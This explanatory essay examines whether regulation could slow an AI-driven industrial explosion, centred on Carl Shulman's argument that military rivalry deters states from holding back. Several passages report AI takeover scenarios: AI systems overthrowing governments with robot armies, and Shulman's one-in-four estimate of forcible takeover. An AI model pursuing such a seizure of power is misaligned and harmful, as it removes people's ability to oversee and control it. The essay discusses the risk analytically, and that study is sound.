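# Will regulation slow an AI industrial explosion? Carl Shulman's argument from military competition

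## The industrial explosion and the regulation objection

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of very fast growth in physical production. It would begin once robots and factories run by AI could build more robots and factories with little or no human labour. A related idea is the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up as a result. People who doubt that physical production could grow so fast often point out that governments already restrict housing, power stations and genetically modified crops, and would presumably restrict this too.

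Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has advised the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thinks this reason is much weaker than it looks, because a state that held back would fall behind armed rivals that did not. He makes this argument in two podcast interviews. Dwarkesh Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* and *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, from June 2023, contain the industrial and military premises. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, from June 2024, the host Rob Wiblin presses him on regulation. Shulman told Wiblin he thinks it more likely than not that such a transition will clearly begin within twenty years.

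### From human hands to robot factories

Shulman assumes that AI can already do the thinking part of any job. Software gains come first because a better program can run immediately on every installed chip, while better machines have to be built. Hands are the scarce input for physical work. He told Patel that robot hands are expensive partly because manufacturers make so few of them, which is partly because nobody has the software to control them well. AI would solve the software problem, but manufacturers would still have to make the hands.

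Humans supply the physical labour at first. An untrained worker wears a headset connected to a smartphone, whose camera and microphone feed the AI, and the AI tells the worker what to do next. Shulman points out that even factory workers spend most of their working time looking at things and deciding what to change, and only a limited part of it moving anything. He roughly estimates that if hand motions make up something like 10% of work in a rich country, moving people from offices into physical tasks could expand manual labour about tenfold. He also notes that mean world income is around $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries earn more than $100,000. He takes this to mean that productivity could rise five- to tenfold, leaving aside the time needed to build tools for these workers.

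The AI-directed workforce then converts the car industry to making robots. Car makers produce over 60 million cars a year and have annual revenue of more than $2 trillion, compared with tens of billions for industrial robot makers. Shulman estimates that if the converted plants produced the same mass of machinery as before, they would make about a billion human-sized robots a year. (This figure is consistent with a car weighing 1.5 tonnes and a robot about 90 kilograms.) His precedent is the Second World War, when American industry, under human management, switched from civilian to military goods over several years and enormously increased military output.

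Comparing cars and robots by mass gives a generous estimate, though. The better industrial robots cost around $50,000, so a billion of them would cost $50 trillion, twenty-five times what the car industry earns. Shulman says that cars are worth "somewhat less" per kilogram than high-end robots, but his own figures imply a wide gap. His estimate of a billion robots holds only if they become far cheaper to make, which he expects. The wartime precedent is also limited, because it shows how quickly a country can convert existing plants to a new product, which is easier than doubling the number of plants.

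That harder task comes in the last step, when robots build robots. Shulman imagines a robot industry ten times the size of today's car industry, or about a third of the present economy, making 10 billion humanoid robots a year. Human manual labor would then hardly matter, and the industry could keep building factories and robots by itself.

### Why the doubling time might be less than a year

The speed of that last step depends on the doubling time, which is how long a stock of robots, factories and supporting equipment needs to produce an equal quantity of itself. Shulman approaches it by asking how quickly a machine earns back its price. A human factory worker can earn $50,000 a year. A robot that matched the best workers and never stopped might produce a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year, so if it cost $50,000, it would earn back its price within months. Shulman calculated for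 80,000 Hours that a $30,000 AI chip earning $100 an hour, a normal wage for a skilled professional, pays for itself even sooner, in 300 hours.

These returns, however, are calculated at current prices, which reflect slow growth. Suppose a factory costs $100 million and runs for ten years. The price of each year's robots then has to include about $10 million of that cost. If the whole system must double within a year, a second factory has to be built by the end of that year, and the price of this year's robots has to include the full $100 million. This is why Shulman says doubling in one year raises capital costs about tenfold. The factor varies by industry. TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and plant and equipment worth about $100 billion, so it would have to somewhat more than double its prices to pay for all of it from one year's sales.

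Shulman expects a fall in costs of at least tenfold to offset this rise. Most of a manufacturer's wage bill pays for skill and education, which AI would supply very cheaply. Mass production would lower costs further, as it has in other industries, and so would new designs and expert supervision of every stage. He suggests that a $50,000 robot might eventually cost perhaps $5,000 without the rush. If rushing raises that cost tenfold, the robot would again cost $50,000, but it would do hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of work a year. This gives a doubling time of less than a year, which he expects to shrink to months as the technology improves.

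The tenfold fall in cost is Shulman's judgment, and he offers no dataset for it. But without it, the robot would cost something like $500,000 and pay for itself in a year or two, which is still very fast compared with a world economy that doubles about every fifteen years. The argument depends more on the assumption that robots can perform every task in the chain, from the mine to the finished factory, so that no bottleneck (an input that cannot grow quickly) limits everything else.

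Shulman has some supporting evidence from energy. The leading solar cells already take less than a year to generate the energy used to make them, and the best thin-film cells in equatorial deserts take about two-thirds of a year. The price of solar panels has fallen from around $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to about $1. He thinks another tenfold improvement would cut the doubling time for energy to about a month. Physics permits even faster copying, since cyanobacteria can double in as little as 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days.

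Wiblin objected that larger and more complicated organisms breed more slowly, and that an economy is very complicated. Shulman accepted the trend but attributed much of it to scarce food and, in humans, long years of learning. Farmers who give chickens unlimited feed get enormous birds in six weeks, and a trained AI can be copied without repeating its education. Wiblin was also unsure about a comparison with Tesla and Amazon, which grew by 30% to 50% a year, because a company, unlike a whole economy, can draw trained people and equipment from the economy around it. Shulman replied that Tesla had to build factories, and came to use so large a share of the world's batteries that its suppliers must have expanded too. This is a fair answer for batteries, but it doesn't show that every supplier could expand that fast at once. Shulman conceded that someone who believed manufacturing was already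 close to its physical limits could argue for a doubling time of two or even four years.

### Forethought's estimate

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examine the same question in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They divide the process into AI-directed human labour, then fully autonomous robot factories, and finally nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that build larger structures.

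"The Industrial Explosion" estimates that AI-directed labour would give a one-time gain of about tenfold in physical output, based on three factors multiplied together. Bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best gives a factor of about 2, since studies within firms find the very best workers 1.5 to 2 times as productive as the average. Bringing ordinary firms up to the level of top firms gives about 3, and moving office workers into manual jobs gives another 2. The product is 12, which the paper rounds down to 10. The last factor seems the shakiest, because it requires very many people to take up manual work quickly.

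They make two calculations for the robot factories, both assuming present-day machinery and plentiful AI to run it. In the first, the physical capital used by American manufacturing in 2022 was worth about twice the value the sector added that year. This suggests a doubling time of two years, which better management by AI might cut by a factor of two to four. The second calculation is for a single humanoid robot. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year, and a robot working day and night at twice the average pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. The cost of new factories and rushed construction raises the payback time to between one and two years, and savings on human brainwork lower it to about one year.

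Forethought estimates a first doubling time of roughly a year, a little slower than Shulman's estimate, although one line in the appendix says "a few years". Growth would then speed up. Judging by other industries, the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled, and the doubling time might eventually fall to a minimum of days or weeks.

This is not independent confirmation, because Davidson's earlier work on the speed of AI progress grew out of work by Shulman, who advised on it. Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) also uses data on American industry to estimate that output would double roughly every year, but Binder is one of the two people whom Davidson and Hadshar thank for suggesting their capital calculation. The similar estimates therefore come from a small circle of researchers. The stock of industrial robots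 is currently growing far more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics reported in September 2026, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, that factories installed just over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, bringing the stock to 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier.

### Where rules could apply

According to the regulation objection, laws and political resistance will prevent an industrial explosion or slow it greatly. In raising it with Shulman, Wiblin said that growth on this scale would at some point mean building thousands of nuclear plants, or the equivalent in solar panels, every couple of months, while the world now struggles to build a dozen plants a year. Shulman agreed that rich countries restrict even ordinary construction, and that legal limits on building in New York and San Francisco push housing prices to several times the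 cost of construction.

The earliest place to intervene is the training of the AI itself. Shulman told Patel that the United States and allied countries could require a government safety inspection before any company deployed a training run much larger than earlier ones. He also favours tracking advanced chips, so that governments know where they are and can regulate later if they need to. He warned 80,000 Hours that such a system would take years to set up, and that by then AI capabilities might be doubling every few months.

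Governments could also allow the AI but ban particular applications or robots, as Shulman mentions. The stage of AI-directed labour looks especially exposed because it depends on cameras and microphones that follow workers all day. Privacy or labour law could restrict that monitoring, or a trade union could oppose it, long before anyone builds a robot factory. Liability rules would make robots less profitable, since an owner who must pay for the damage a robot does would have to insure it out of its earnings. In Forethought's example, a premium equal to half of the robot's $240,000 in earnings would lengthen the simple payback time from five months to ten.

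Building permits would probably matter little while car plants were switching to making robots, since the buildings already exist. They would matter a great deal afterwards, when each doubling of the economy required new factories, mines and power lines. A two-year wait for a permit is a minor nuisance in an economy that doubles every fifteen years, but a serious obstacle in one that could otherwise double in six months, unless builders can apply well ahead. The problem is worse for energy, because each new factory needs power and power stations need their own permits.

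### Preventing, delaying and slowing

Regulation could prevent the explosion, delay its start, or lengthen its doubling time. Arguments about regulation often fail to distinguish these effects, but evidence for one may be of very little use in assessing the others.

Prevention is the hardest outcome for regulation to achieve. The rules would have to keep working everywhere the explosion could begin, because a single regulatory haven (a place that permits what others forbid) could be enough to start it. Most of Shulman's reply addresses the possibility of prevention. He argues that a major power left out of the expansion would be helpless against one that had gone through it.

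Regulation could more easily delay an industrial explosion than slow it once it starts. Inspections or a ban in the leading countries might postpone the start by months or years, even if production later grew at full speed. In the second part of his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman said that having two years rather than two months for certain AI safety tasks could make an enormous difference.

A longer doubling time has a larger effect on the calendar. Humanity now uses less than a thousandth of the energy that Shulman thinks the Earth could sustain, which leaves room for about ten doublings. The time until growth reaches that limit is therefore roughly

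time to limit = delay before the start + 10 × doubling time.

Because the expansion takes ten doublings, adding a year to the doubling time adds ten years to the total, while a one-year delay adds only one. If output doubled every month, the expansion would finish within a single term of office, but yearly doubling would stretch it over a decade and give voters and legislators several chances to change course. Shulman told Wiblin that even somebody strongly in favour of growth might prefer the yearly pace.

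Davidson defines explosive growth as economic output rising 30% a year, which means doubling about every two years and seven months. If output would otherwise double every month, regulation could slow growth thirtyfold, a far larger effect than most laws have, and it would still meet that definition.

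## Shulman's argument that rival states will not hold back

Shulman's reply to the regulation objection, that no major power will hold back alone while its rivals go ahead, predates the podcasts. Other writers had already claimed that attempts to regulate AI would fail because jurisdictions compete, and some cited the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, examined how AI differs from nuclear weapons in this respect. In a short paper on AI arms races, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) concluded that states would gain more from a treaty on AI than from nuclear treaties, but would find it harder to coordinate.

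### The premises

Shulman's argument is spread across the two interviews. His first premise is that industrial growth can quickly be turned into military power. He told Patel in 2023 that a country with a large robot industry could produce military equipment quickly, and in 2024 he told 80,000 Hours that this equipment might be 100 billion drones the size of insects. No army could find enough human pilots for them, so they would have to steer themselves, which would also keep them working where an enemy jams the radio. His first premise seems the safest, since American factories made a similar switch to military production in the Second World War.

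He also claims that a lead of a year or two could defeat even nuclear deterrence, which normally protects the weaker country because a few surviving warheads can do terrible damage. Shulman told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that a state with a vastly larger industry could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, and could send tiny drones across the border to find and sabotage nuclear weapons. He had already suggested to Patel that AI might pick out hidden submarines and truck-mounted missiles from sensor data. The leading state could then disarm its rival without heavy casualties on either side.

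Shulman's historical evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. He puts the casualty ratio at hundreds or even a thousand to one and attributes much of it to guided weapons. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A country attacking a nuclear power would have to find or stop nearly every warhead on the first attempt, and even a small chance of losing several cities might deter it.

Shulman and Armstrong give a better reason why a lead could be decisive. They agree that a state slightly behind in drones, say, can still deter attack with older weapons. During an intelligence explosion, however, a delay of a few months could leave a state many generations of technology behind, and they think a gap that large is much more likely than a one-generation gap to let the leader safely disarm its rival. Leads of several years have happened before. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952,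 1960 and 1964, even though the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and Britain formally took part in it.

The leader might not need to attack anyone. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that most of the sunlight that reaches the Earth falls on the oceans and Antarctica, and that most of that area lies outside any state's territory, as do the Moon and the asteroids. If one country's robots occupied these places first, latecomers might never catch up, even if their technology eventually became as good. The leader wouldn't have to find every submarine to do this. But a rival whose nuclear weapons still worked could threaten to use them to stop the seizure.

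Shulman further assumes that leaders will see all this. In the 2023 interview he said that people in rival countries were already arguing that their own country must not fall behind. In 2024 he pointed to American export controls on advanced chips, and to American and Chinese subsidies for their own chip industries, when AI had hardly affected the balance of power. He isn't certain that leaders will see it early, and one of his fears is that governments will recognise the stakes only late in the process and then scramble for control.

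The remaining premise is that states distrust each other, which Shulman stated most clearly to Patel. He said governments would authorise a robot build-up "if we don't resolve the current problems of international distrust". A major power left out of the expansion "would be helpless" against one that had gone through it, so a government that cannot trust its rivals to hold back will not hold back either. Fear of moving too fast doesn't solve this because, as he told 80,000 Hours, people who wanted to keep up would also appeal to safety, by asking how frightening it would be if other places were growing at full speed.

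These premises serve different purposes in the two interviews. Shulman and Patel were discussing how AI systems might overthrow human governments, and the arms race came up as a reason people might build the robot armies that would make this possible. A year later, Shulman used the same rivalry to explain to Wiblin why states would not accept rules that kept them out of the expansion.

### What a one-year lead is worth

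The value of a lead depends on the doubling time. If two countries follow the same path and one starts L years earlier, its industry is larger by a factor of

ratio = 2^(L/d),

where d is the doubling time in years. Shulman gave 80,000 Hours the example of a stock of machines that doubles twelve times in a year and ends up 4,096 times as large. The other figures here are illustrations from the same formula.

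| Doubling time | Ratio after a one-year lead | Ratio after a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 3 months | 16 | 256 |
| 6 months | 4 | 16 |
| 1 year | 2 | 4 |

The largest figure should not be taken literally, because the Earth allows only about ten doublings and a country would have to expand into space to go much beyond that.

With yearly doubling, a one-year lead makes the leader's industry only twice as large, which would hardly threaten deterrence by itself. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's at market exchange rates, and Russia's nuclear weapons still deter the United States. Forethought and Shulman both expect the first doublings to take about a year, so quantity alone would become decisive only later, when doubling times had fallen to a few months. Better technology could matter sooner. In the slower scenario that Shulman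 described to 80,000 Hours, a year would still bring one or two decades of technical progress at today's pace, and he considers a gap of a few decades enough to explain the outcome of the Gulf War.

If two equal countries start together, and one limits itself to doubling every year while the other doubles every month, then after t years the faster country is ahead by a factor of 2^(12t − t), or 2^(11t). It is nearly 7 times larger after three months, 45 times after six months and 2,048 times after a year, which would be a disaster for the country that limited itself.

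If both countries keep to the limit, though, a one-year head start gives the leader a twofold advantage instead of a 4,096-fold one. A joint limit therefore removes most of the reward for being first, which makes slowing down together very valuable, even though slowing down alone is reckless. But a country that secretly returned to monthly doubling would have a tenfold advantage in under four months, so the other would have to detect this quickly.

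All of this assumes that a country's entire industry doubles. In practice only the automated part would double, and it would start small because, as Shulman remarked to Patel, there are not many robots yet. Suppose the automated part begins at a thousandth of a country's industry and the rest does not grow. Twelve doublings would then make total industry about 5 times as large, instead of 4,096 times.

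A small start would give rivals little time if the automated part of industry doubled every month, because it would equal the old industry after ten months, rather than the ten years it would need with yearly doubling. Converting car plants to make robots would skip many of these doublings, which is one reason that step matters so much to Shulman's scenario. Rivals would still probably have some time to copy the technology or negotiate. They could also threaten force before the gap opened, and Wiblin suggested that one bloc might regard another's head start as almost a hostile act.

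### Regulatory havens

Shulman also has an economic argument, which would apply even if nobody feared a war. He told 80,000 Hours that places such as China and Dubai already build cities at incredible rates, and that a local government may go to great lengths to attract investors if the revenue is large enough. He thinks that if the United States forbade the construction that would give its people incomes of a million dollars a year, the United Arab Emirates would still allow it if doing so could raise its own income a hundredfold.

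The Emirates produce about half a percent of world output, so a hundredfold increase, which takes fewer than seven doublings, would bring them to about half of today's world output. Shulman expects such success to put pressure on stricter countries, and he thinks voters would demand faster growth if they knew it could soon bring cures for diseases that were killing people. AI would also make regulation less burdensome, since it could supply unlimited cheap lawyers to handle the paperwork and advisers to help officials adapt the rules.

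A small haven, however, would need advanced chips and robots from abroad to get started, and the few countries that control their supply could refuse to sell. Shulman told Patel that the centralised supply chain gives governments a chance to regulate globally before the dangerous stage begins. Large powers could also impose sanctions on a haven or invade it. The economic argument therefore seems most convincing when a great power is the haven or protects one, and in either case the outcome again depends on rivalry between the great powers.

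### Nuclear power or nuclear weapons?

Shulman doesn't think past restrictions on nuclear power and genetically modified crops are much evidence about an industrial explosion, though people who expect regulation to hold AI back often cite them. He agrees that governments have restricted nuclear power far more than its safety record justifies. He notes that coal and gas kill enormous numbers of people through air pollution, yet Germany and Japan still turned against nuclear plants after Fukushima.

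One difference is that a country gives up less by refusing nuclear power than by refusing a robot economy. France gets a large share of its electricity from nuclear plants at low cost, but a neighbour without them only pays somewhat more for power and suffers more pollution. France also could not supply the whole world with energy ten times cheaper than fossil fuels, so most of the possible benefit of nuclear power is lost if most countries reject it. Shulman makes the same point about genetically modified crops. A robot economy, by contrast, could keep growing from the places that allowed it, first into trading partners and later into the oceans and space.

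The other difference is military, since civilian reactors did not determine who won the Cold War. Nuclear weapons had no close substitute, and Shulman says the major powers all either built them or relied on an ally that had them. He thinks an automated economy would have some of the same strategic attraction, and far larger economic benefits than nuclear power offered. The comparison is persuasive for great powers but less so for other countries. Sweden and Switzerland, for example, belonged to no nuclear alliance, and both considered building a bomb and decided against it.

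Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) also think that AI regulation will look more like nuclear arms control than like nuclear energy regulation. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, their review of the economic arguments, written at the research group Epoch AI, they point out that states do agree on nuclear arms control, but the agreements are quite imperfect and have not stopped proliferation.

They nevertheless consider the regulation objection more plausible than it was a decade earlier, because training advanced AI requires enormous amounts of computing and the hardware is hard to hide. They estimate that governments could enforce limits for some time on training runs above about 10^27 operations. Governments could also deliberately create a bottleneck by requiring human supervision in courts and hospitals, or interpret intellectual property law so strictly that developers ran short of data.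 A large and visible failure of an AI system might frighten people into adopting such measures.

But these limits become harder to enforce as software improves. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two estimates of how quickly the computing needed for a given performance halves, 16 months and 9 months. If such rates continued for five years, the same training run would need roughly 13 to 100 times less computing. This decline has no obvious stopping point, because the human brain shows that human-level performance requires no more energy or data than a person uses. A government would have to keep lowering its threshold to match, and Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that lasting enforcement could eventually require surveillance on a scale no state has attempted.

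Their historical example is England, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took workers, machines and blueprints out of the country from the 1780s to the 1840s, when the government gave up and repealed the bans. This is good evidence that one country will struggle to keep a valuable technology to itself, so it counts against relying on export controls to suppress havens. It is much weaker evidence about an agreement between rivals to hold back, since England's competitors wanted the machines and had not agreed to go without them.

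Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth, though they accept that it might delay AI's economic effects. They count explosive growth as blocked only if regulation keeps growth near its historical rate for several decades, so regulation could fail that test and still slow growth a great deal. Shulman gave them feedback on the paper, so their agreement with him is not entirely independent.

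### Why Shulman still wants regulation

Shulman thinks regulation could slow an AI industrial explosion, and he does not want his own side to race. He told 80,000 Hours that if the great powers could agree on ways to limit the fear of a sudden military advantage, "you could see a significant slowdown". He was willing to debate whether the chance of such a slowdown was 10%, 30%, 70% or 90%, and he allowed that the importance of the issue might increase the demand for regulation. But he rejects the inference from housing disputes in rich cities that states will forgo something like the Industrial Revolution packed into a few years.

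Shulman also has strong reasons to want a slower pace. At full speed, he said, a leader would see as much change in one term as a British prime minister elected in 1800 would have seen by staying in power until today. In 2023 he told Patel that he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at about one in four or one in five. He considered it "a clear win" to take one to three years over the most dangerous stage, instead of a few months, if that could avert even a 10% risk of catastrophe.

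Competition makes the risk worse. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each with an incentive to skimp on safety to win. Adding teams, or increasing the enmity between them, can raise the danger of disaster. Shulman described the same problem to Patel among private companies only months apart, and called it "extremely important" that government step in to prevent this kind of race. He also said that a country one or two years ahead can put off building dangerous robot armies, but becomes more likely to take the risk as others catch up. So a leader that slowed down alone might lose the lead that allowed it to be careful.

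Shulman thinks an agreement is possible because each bloc would probably dislike being helpless more than it would enjoy dominating the others. Suppose, for example, that a government values dominance at +1, helplessness at −3 and a secure balance of power at 0. If its chance of winning the race is p, racing is worth p − 3(1 − p), which is better than the balance of power only if p is above 75%. Two rivals cannot both have a chance that high, but both might believe they do, and a government already far ahead might be right.

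This is a good reason to negotiate early, while nobody knows who would win. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that he wants governments to make such deals, and set up ways to verify and enforce them, before the scramble starts. He told Patel that it might also help to have clear experimental evidence that AI systems would seize power if they could, since each government would then have more reason to believe that the others were also afraid. But in June 2026 the historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement.

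## The case for slower, politically constrained adoption

Even without a treaty, an industrial explosion might be slow. Each country could pass ordinary laws that protect jobs or require human supervision, and firms could take decades to reorganise around AI. Many economists expect something like this, and parts of their argument would hold even if every government wanted to go as fast as possible.

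### Bottlenecks made by law

For the regulation objection, Erdil and Besiroglu cite three pieces from 2021, by the economist Benjamin Jones, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, a review of a report by Davidson, Jones considers growth of 30% a year very unlikely, mainly because the things an economy does badly end up limiting its growth. He notes that in 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. But productive farming made food cheap, and agriculture fell from about half of GDP to a couple of percent, so further progress in farming now hardly affects total GDP.

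Jones expects politics to add to the bottlenecks. If a new technology made aeroplanes obsolete, their owners and pilots would try to block it, and doctors, lawyers and public-sector unions would presumably do the same with AI. Governments already struggle to help displaced workers at ordinary growth rates. Most of the world's people also live in countries that have failed to adopt existing technologies, which seems to be his best evidence that large gains don't guarantee adoption. He also doubted that machine learning was anywhere close to taking over general cognitive work, but that reason is much weaker now than it was in 2021.

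Erdil and Besiroglu have a formula for how much a bottleneck matters. Suppose AI does all but a share f of the tasks in an economy, and does them in practically unlimited amounts. Output then rises at most by a factor of

maximum gain = f^((1 − ρ)/ρ),

where ρ is a number below zero that measures how poorly tasks replace one another. The further ρ is below zero, the worse the bottleneck. The gain has two parts, which multiply. The abundance of automated tasks raises output by f^(1/ρ), and the workers and machines that used to do those tasks move to the remaining ones, which raises it by another 1/f.

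The formula works the same way whether a task is technically hard to automate or a law reserves it for people. If ρ = −1, for example, output can grow at most 100-fold when the law reserves 10% of tasks for people, and at most fourfold when it reserves half.

| Share of tasks reserved for people | Maximum gain if freed workers and machines move to the reserved tasks | Maximum gain if they cannot move |
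|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 times | 10 times |
| 25% | 16 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times |

The last column is relevant to licensed professions, because a licensing law that kept AI out of medicine would also make it hard for laid-off office workers to become doctors.

All of these limit the level of output, but how fast output grows depends on how long the economy takes to reach the limit. At 30% a year, output quadruples in a little over five years. So even a law reserving half of all tasks for humans would allow a few years of explosive growth if AI took over the other half that quickly. Spread over thirty years, the same fourfold gain would mean growth of less than 5% a year. A hundredfold gain over thirty years would mean about 17% a year, which is extraordinary but still below Davidson's threshold.

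The result depends heavily on ρ. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson replied that a standard value of ρ, −½, gives a fourfold increase. The full formula gives an eightfold increase for that value, and at least a twofold increase even with the worst bottleneck, so both seem to have left out the workers who would move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates for the American economy that put ρ between −1.2 and −0.14, and they think it would have to be below about −2 to block a massive increase. But those estimates measure how easily firms replace workers with machines when the law allows it, and a legal ban could be harder to work around.

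Shulman thinks firms would work around laws requiring humans to make certain decisions. He told 80,000 Hours that a human would rubber-stamp whatever the AI advisers recommended, much as chief executives and politicians already sign documents their subordinates wrote. Davidson gave Jones a similar answer. The f in the formula is the share of work people must actually do, which may be much smaller than the share the law assigns them. If AI did nine-tenths of the work within a reserved 10% of tasks, f would fall to 1% and the limit would rise from 100 times to 10,000 times. Jones replied that any part of the job still needing a doctor or lawyer would become the new bottleneck, which is true, but the limit would still be far higher.

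The effect of regulation also depends heavily on which tasks the law reserves for humans. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if people prefer human service, energy use, chip production and military strength could grow explosively even while GDP did not. Similarly, a country whose laws kept AI out of courts and hospitals might have disappointing GDP figures and still build drones at full speed. To slow an industrial explosion, the rules would have to cover mines, power stations and factories.

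In *Heretical thoughts on AI*, Dourado argues that computers, the internet and mobile phones did little for the largest industries because they left the main obstacles in place, such as restrictions on land use and on energy and transport projects. He also mentions clinical trials, whose cost has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of what he calls industry dysfunction.

### A billion little bottlenecks

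The economist Matt Clancy thinks that small obstacles of this kind will together be enough to slow an AI industrial explosion. *The Great Inflection*, a debate between Clancy and Besiroglu published in June 2023, considers what would happen if AI could do most or all human tasks. Clancy gives a 10% to 20% chance of growth at least ten times as fast as in the past century, lasting a decade or more, while Besiroglu gives 65%. Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" from rules like those in the United States, where car makers usually have to sell through dealers, builders need planning permission and environmental reviews, drug companies need clinical trials, and plumbers and cosmetologists need licences. He expects legislators to update these rules eventually, but through slow and messy democratic politics. He says no single obstacle would be decisive, and some industries might have none,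 but their products would become cheap and make up little of the economy.

Besiroglu replied that the enormous value of AI would give people powerful incentives to remove or bypass the rules. He also raised the possibility that if human labour lost most of its value, workers would lose much of their political influence and governments could automate the suppression of protest. The people who profited from AI might then write the regulations. Clancy objected that these predictions assume AI is already very powerful. If bottlenecks keep its economic effects small, there will also be little pressure for reform.

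By this formula, Shulman and Clancy could both be right at different times. With ρ = −1, reducing the reserved share of tasks from 50% to 49% raises the limit on output by only about 4%, a small gain for fighting a determined profession. Reducing it from 10% to 9% raises the limit by about 23%. Because each repeal makes the next one more valuable, reform might be slow while many rules remain and speed up once few are left. Shulman's claim that costly rules come under pressure seems most plausible near the end of this process, and Clancy's prediction at the beginning. Military rivalry could start the process sooner, since a government frightened by a rival's factories would not wait for GDP figures to justify reform.

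Shulman also accepts that growth would slow if some essential step took a fixed number of days, such as growing a crystal or cooling metal. But he told 80,000 Hours that he had not found a good candidate, and he thinks researchers could replace many slow experiments with simulations or run them in parallel. A law can easily create a fixed delay, however. Two years of compulsory environmental monitoring would take two years even with a million AI workers.

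### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a broader reason to expect delay in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people to adopt those products as separate stages. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a notice for a talk by Narayanan, summarises their view that the effects of advanced AI will unfold slowly even if they are transformative. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan puts the timescale at decades and lists a "speed limit" for every stage. For example, a capable product may be too unreliable to use, and its users need time to learn. At the last stage, organisations, laws and norms have to change.

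Narayanan's historical analogy is the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole factory. He also argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over many years. If he is right, slow adoption also slows the improvement of AI itself. This directly challenges Shulman, who starts from AI that can already do the thinking part of any job.

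Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warns readers against adopting its view just because one model, GPT-5, disappointed people. By the same reasoning, one impressive model would not refute the view. A better test is how quickly organisations reorganise once a capable, reliable model is available. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, concedes that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It also argues that the United States must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive ones, which is much the same pressure Shulman describes.

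Shulman would say that most of these speed limits come from how slowly people learn. He told 80,000 Hours that chip makers struggle to expand largely because they have to recruit and train skilled staff and because they fear building plants that nobody will need. AI would supply the skill immediately, and very high returns would remove most of the fear. In the electrification example, owners also had to rebuild old factories, whereas a robot industry could build new ones around AI from the start. A firm whose managers refused to change might lose its market to a firm without human managers. These seem good answers to delays from learning and organisation, but they don't address laws, which new firms also have to obey.

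In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies a similar argument to competition between states. He thinks the countries that gain most are those that spread a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or machine tools, most widely through their economies, which takes decades. He disputes the common view that a country rises by being first in a new industry. For instance, Germany was ahead in the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power, which Ding attributes to its broad use of new machinery and its large supply of ordinary engineers.

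If AI spreads in the same way, a government could spend a year or two on safety rules without becoming helpless. Shulman's best answer is again that AI supplies its own engineers, so the skills that took the United States decades to build could be copied in days. Even on Ding's view, a country whose laws kept AI out of most industries would still fall behind, only more slowly.

### Regulators who copy one another

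Shulman expects that if one country forbids robot factories, a regulatory haven will allow them. But in *The World Forager Elite* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson considers the claim that American regulation held back nuclear power and aviation, and asks why dozens of other countries did not profit by allowing what the United States restricted. He argues that people who shape policy in different countries belong to a single international community and want its respect, so they adopt similar rules without any treaty. He thinks this also explains why so many governments responded to Covid in similar ways.

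Nuclear power and aviation are fairly weak examples, because the great powers had military reasons to control who got nuclear technology, and airlines need common rules to fly between countries. Covid is a mixed example. In 2020 no government let researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, although this might have saved months. Britain began the first study of deliberate infection in 2021, when vaccines were already in use. But Sweden kept most of its shops and primary schools open while China sealed off whole cities.

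Payment for kidneys may support Hanson better. Iran has allowed it for decades, while nearly every other country forbids it and few have shown interest in following. So a haven can exist for a long time without changing other countries' rules. But a robot economy could keep growing until it dwarfed the rest of the world's economy, which a kidney market cannot do.

Governments can also copy each other's permissive policies. New Zealand began auctioning rights to use radio frequencies around 1990, the United States followed in 1994, and many other governments then did the same. Davidson expected permissive AI policies to spread this way too, though he conceded to Jones that political resistance could cause significant delays.

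Hanson's argument seems most convincing for small, open countries whose officials care about their reputation abroad. A government like the Emirates' might well hesitate to permit something that every respectable country had condemned. The argument is weaker for the United States and China, because their defence ministries worry more about each other's weapons than about international opinion. If they did copy each other, they might both build robot factories rather than both restrict them.

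### Richer people and safety

The last argument for slower growth, which Wiblin suggested to Shulman, is that after a few doublings people would be so rich, and have so much to lose, that they would give up some growth to make the transition safer. Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) analyses this choice.

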